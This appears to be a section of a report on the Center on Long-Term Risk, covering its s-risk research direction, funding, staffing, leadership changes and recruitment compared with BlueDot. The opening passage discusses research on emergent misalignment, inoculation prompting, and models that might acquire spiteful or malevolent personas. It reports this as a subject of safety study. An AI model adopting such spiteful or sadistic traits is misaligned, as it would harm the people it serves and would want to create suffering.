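It matters more where the two concerns call for different research. Most studies of emergent misalignment have another language model score each answer for alignment, often from 0 to 100, and count the low scores. Careless medical advice and delight in somebody's pain can both score badly, although only the second suggests an AI that would want to create suffering. A method could therefore improve the average score without changing the rare answers that matter most for s-risks. Wichers and colleagues also note that inoculation works only if developers know in advance which behaviour they want to avoid. A company that has not considered spite is therefore unlikely to inoculate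 against it.

This may help explain why CLR changed direction in 2026. Its papers in the first half of the year were about controlling which personality traits, of any kind, a model learns. It has since decided to focus on malevolent personas and plans to publish a new agenda. AI companies have commercial reasons to improve inoculation prompting, so CLR can add more by studying traits they might ignore. The change could reduce outside interest in its work, since a paper on sadism has fewer obvious uses than one on cheating. But if CLR develops a good test for distinguishing malice from other bad behaviour, other researchers could use it as easily as they have used inoculation prompting, and would then be measuring something CLR specifically worries about.

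## The size of the subfield and the effect of separate recruitment

CLR had only slightly more staff in November 2026 than it had budgeted for in 2020, although far more people were entering AI safety by then. Separate recruitment may be part of the reason, but CLR has usually had more applicants than it could take. At various times it has instead lacked money, stable leadership and researchers senior enough to supervise others.

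### CLR's money and staff since 2020

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) planned to spend $994,000 in 2020 and expected to have 7.4 full-time-equivalent staff. Not all of them worked on s-risks, since EAF was still raising money from professional poker players for other charities. By the end of that year, the Center on Long-Term Risk had about ten full-time-equivalent staff.

The Center on Long-Term Risk ran short of money at the end of 2022, which it blamed on unspecified "recent events". It cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 percent and accepted voluntary pay cuts from its staff, but still had enough money for only six months. It asked donors for $750,000 to last nine months, or $2.17 million to last a year and reverse some of the cuts. Gross salaries in its *CLR Budget 2023* (2023) came to £718,000, a third less than the £1.07 million in its *CLR Budget 2022* (2022).

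The shortage was brief. CLR budgeted for £2.06 million of income in 2023 but received £3.04 million, leaving a surplus of just over £1 million. The audited figures come from CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023 and 2024), and the income and spending match the Charity Commission's register entry, *Center on Long-Term Risk*.

| Period | Income | Spending | Average staff | Income from related parties |
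|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £3.38m | £1.72m | 9 | £2.73m (81%) |
| 2023 | £3.04m | £2.01m | 12.7 | £1.63m (54%) |
| 2024 | £2.31m | £2.36m | 17 | £0.47m (20%) |

CLR's average number of staff rose to 17 in 2024, but its salary bill fell by about 10 percent and the number of employees earning £60,000 or more fell from nine to five. Many of the extra staff were probably junior or temporary. Some temporary contracts ended late in the year, and the average may include summer fellows.

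Related parties are people or organisations with close ties to a charity, such as its trustees or bodies they help to run. The accounts don't name the ones that gave CLR money. Their falling share suggests that CLR came to depend less on insiders, though a change of trustees could also have lowered it. For example, the chair of the board left in July 2023, and a donor connected to CLR only through him would then have stopped counting as a related party.

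In October 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) named four institutional funders: Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Community Foundation Ireland. Macroscopic has the closest ties to CLR. Jonas Vollmer co-founded both organisations, and Clifton works at one and is a trustee of the other.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Budget* (2025) sets planned spending at £1.5 million, more than a third less than CLR spent in 2024. CLR had left an expensive office, so it budgeted £153,000 for office costs, compared with £602,000 for rent and maintenance in 2024. The 2024 total also included £282,000 of depreciation, which the 2025 total leaves out. Planned spending on employees was £880,000, slightly more than the £857,000 spent in 2024.

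In December 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk asked for $400,000 to hire three to five people in 2026 and pay for more computing while keeping a year's spending in reserve. Its *Team* page listed nine staff in November 2026, six of them researchers. The page also listed four research affiliates, who may work part-time.

### Comparisons with the wider field

80,000 Hours estimated in a 2022 profile that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks, and the estimate was still on the page in October 2025. The profile gives no count or method, so the estimate is best treated as an informed guess that may be out of date. If it is still right, CLR's staff and affiliates make up more than a quarter of the field.

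In November 2026 BlueDot said it had trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and raised $71 million in total. Elsewhere it gives the number trained as 12,000. Either number is far larger than the 80,000 Hours estimate of fewer than 50 s-risk workers, or the eight fellows CLR took in 2026, but they measure different things. BlueDot's total includes everyone who has taken a course in about four years, whereas the 80,000 Hours estimate is for people working at one time. A course can take as little as 25 hours, a fellowship is two months of research, and a researcher may spend years on the subject.

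CLR's reading courses are the closest match for BlueDot's, and they taught very few people. The S-risk Introductory Fellowship had 24 participants in early 2023 and 23 in early 2024. The gap is smaller for research training if it is measured in hours. CLR lists 65 summer fellows from 2020 to 2026, who spent about 21,000 hours on research if each worked 40 hours a week for eight weeks. BlueDot's 10,000 graduates are more than 150 times as many people, but they would have spent 250,000 hours on a 25-hour course, about 12 times the fellows' total.

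The two organisations' funding is also hard to compare. BlueDot's $71 million is the total it has ever raised, including any money it hasn't yet spent. CLR received about £8.7 million between July 2021 and the end of 2024, and spent most of it on research and offices rather than teaching.

### If one graduate in 1,000 pursued s-risks

If BlueDot's courses had covered s-risks and one in 1,000 of 10,000 graduates had gone on to pursue the subject, that would be ten people. The rate is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

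Ten people is slightly more than the eight fellows CLR took in 2026, but BlueDot took about four years to train its graduates, so the courses would have produced two or three such people a year. Ten would still be a large addition to the whole field, an increase of a fifth if 50 people work on s-risks and a third if 30 do.

| Invented rate | People out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
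| 1 in 100 | 100 |

The figure in the last row seems much too high. BlueDot says hundreds of its alumni now work on making AI go well. If that means 300, 100 people pursuing s-risks would be a third of them, which is hard to believe for a subject that most AI safety researchers don't prioritise. Ten would be one in 30, which is at least possible.

CLR reported that in 2022 it had individual contact with more than 150 people who might have contributed to its mission. It thought that perhaps five to ten of them, or about 3 to 7 percent, could become really valuable members of the s-risk community. Because these people had already come into contact with CLR, the rate among ordinary course graduates would be far lower.

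The effect also depends on what "pursue" means. If the ten people only applied to CLR's fellowship, the number of fellows wouldn't change, because CLR fills its places anyway. Some of the new applicants might be better than those CLR would otherwise have taken, but that is a smaller gain. The field would grow only if someone paid and supervised the ten people, or if they worked on s-risks in jobs they could get without CLR's help. For example, an engineer at an AI company who had heard of s-risks could test models for spite and would take up very little of CLR's time.

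### Departures since 2023

Losing one person can do a lot of harm to a small organisation, and CLR has lost several people in key posts. Clifton reported in December 2023 that three staff had left that year and two had joined. Those who left included CLR's community-building staff, whom CLR did not replace immediately because its funding was uncertain. Four people led operations at different times between mid-2023 and the end of 2024.

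Until 2023, a group of lead researchers led CLR jointly with the director of operations. Clifton then became its only executive director and held the post for about a year and a half.

In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton (2025) explained that he was stepping down because he had become increasingly convinced that people are clueless about whether attempts to reduce s-risks decrease or increase expected suffering. A project might prevent an enormous amount of suffering or cause it, and he no longer thought he could tell which was more likely. The rest of CLR's conceptual research team had reached a similar view, but the board and the other staff had not.

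Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook as managing director and Mia Taylor as interim research director, took his argument seriously. They agreed that work on s-risks is especially exposed to it because the outcomes are so improbable. If a project slightly lowers a tiny probability, an unforeseen side effect could easily raise it by more. They still thought CLR should continue, but they didn't explain in the announcement how they would answer his argument.

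Taylor left at the end of August 2025 to join Forethought, another research organisation. In the announcement, she said she was leaving largely because of ethical differences with CLR's values; she thought something else mattered more. CLR had lost its executive director and then its research director within eight months. The executive director had left because he doubted that the work would help. Neither cut ties with CLR, and both were trustees by November 2026.

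The effects reached people trying to enter the field. Cook had led the community team before his promotion. CLR cut back community building in late 2024, when its leadership was changing and temporary contracts were ending, and broader activities remained a low priority through 2025. It continued its career calls but started no new round of its reading course that year. It has since hired a research community manager.

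Turnover among researchers has been high too. CLR's group on AI conflict had seven members at the end of 2022, including Clifton. Only two of them, Anthony DiGiovanni and Maxime Riché, were still on staff in November 2026. DiGiovanni was on the conceptual team that came to share Clifton's doubts, yet he stayed and now leads the work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). CLR wrote in its summer 2026 update that "very limited capacity" was holding this work back. If he left, both the research and the SPI course would suffer.

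Many small research groups have turnover like this, and people in AI safety can often find better-paid jobs elsewhere. Separate recruitment makes the people who leave harder to replace, though it doesn't cause them to leave. An employer replacing an alignment researcher can look among thousands of people who have studied the basics, while far fewer people already know CLR's subject.

### What CLR gains by recruiting separately

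CLR's method suits a subject in which mistakes could do serious harm. 80,000 Hours thinks it is particularly important for people in this area to understand it well before they try to achieve anything substantial. For example, CLR has been studying when efforts to promote SPIs might undermine them. A newcomer who lobbied AI companies after reading one article would be more likely to do harm than someone who had spent a month on the details with DiGiovanni.

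Small groups also allow close supervision and frank discussion of ideas that CLR doesn't want to publish. In 2025 much of its research on when to intervene was still private. CLR could share such work much more easily with a handful of carefully selected fellows than with thousands of course participants.

Shared background also saves time, as it does in CLR's reading courses. If CLR had to take more people who were unsure about the whole subject, its few researchers might spend much of their time defending it.

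Separate training doesn't require other courses to leave out s-risks. A short reading in a BlueDot course could direct people to CLR, which could still choose and train its researchers as carefully as it does now. The case for separate training is therefore much stronger than the case for not telling newcomers about it.

### Outside criticism

The most serious problem is probably a lack of informed critics. In a field of fewer than 50 people, few know a given problem well enough to find the flaw in a colleague's argument, and fewer still have no professional ties to that colleague. In 2022 CLR published a series of posts on when technical work would reduce conflict between AI systems, aimed at alignment researchers and people concerned with the long-term future, but it got little engagement. CLR had not shared a significant majority of that year's research with its target audiences.

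Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a testimonial for CLR's fundraiser that year. He was glad somebody was doing the work and thought CLR had occasionally made small amounts of progress, but he also thought it spent effort on "obvious dead-ends". He may have been wrong about the dead-ends, but criticism from someone who broadly supports the goal is useful, and more people could offer it if more learned the subject.

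CLR does look for outside views. In February 2026 it held a workshop on how AI companies could make SPIs more likely. The outside participants stressed that the basic concepts needed more work and that CLR should test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. CLR built this advice into the research agenda it published two months later, which suggests that more contact with outsiders would be worth the time.

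On the other hand, the most serious known challenge to CLR's work came from its own executive director. Clifton had believed for six years that reducing s-risks was the most important thing in the world, yet he concluded that he couldn't expect to do it in the way he had hoped. A group that only wanted to confirm its beliefs would probably not have produced that challenge. But it also shows that a small field is vulnerable when a few people change their minds. If the trustees and funders had agreed with Clifton, one of the main organisations working on s-risks might have closed. His new employer, Macroscopic, had not changed its view on cluelessness, which was fortunate for CLR because Macroscopic was also one of its funders.

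### Money, mentors or recruits?

In December 2023 a commenter asked Clifton whether a lack of talent was really the main constraint, given the number of good candidates for entry-level places. Clifton replied that talent and funding were both important constraints, and that giving around $100,000 a year could make a big difference.

Judging by the finances, the main constraint seems to have changed from year to year. At the end of 2019 EAF had $600,000 in its grants fund that it hadn't been able to give out, partly because it had failed to hire an analyst to assess applications. In 2023 CLR didn't have enough money, or at least wasn't confident enough of getting it, to replace its community-building staff quickly.

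In 2024 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) again seems to have been short of people rather than money. Its *CLR Budget 2024* (2024) projected a median case of $2.98 million in income and $1.59 million in spending on employees. CLR's actual income, converted into dollars, was almost exactly as expected, but it spent only about $1.1 million on employees, nearly a third below the median case. It ended the year with £2.5 million in unrestricted reserves. Difficulty in finding recruits is only one explanation for the lower spending, since Clifton's doubts may have made CLR slower to hire and a small part of the budget covered spending by EAF.

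CLR probably finds experienced people harder to recruit than beginners. On its *Work with us* page, it offers £5,000 to anyone who refers a person it then hires into a permanent full-time post, but nothing for referring a fellow. In 2019 EAF already complained that it had no lead researcher with both academic experience and management skills, and it hoped that Clifton would become one. A newcomer who has just finished a BlueDot course can't fill that kind of role.

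But some of today's mentors were once fellows themselves. DiGiovanni was a summer fellow in 2020, and Cook and Warncke were fellows later. If more people had heard of s-risks in 2021 or 2022, a few of them might be supervising fellows now. A wider intake would probably add to the load on CLR's mentors for the first few years and reduce it later, if enough of the new people stayed.
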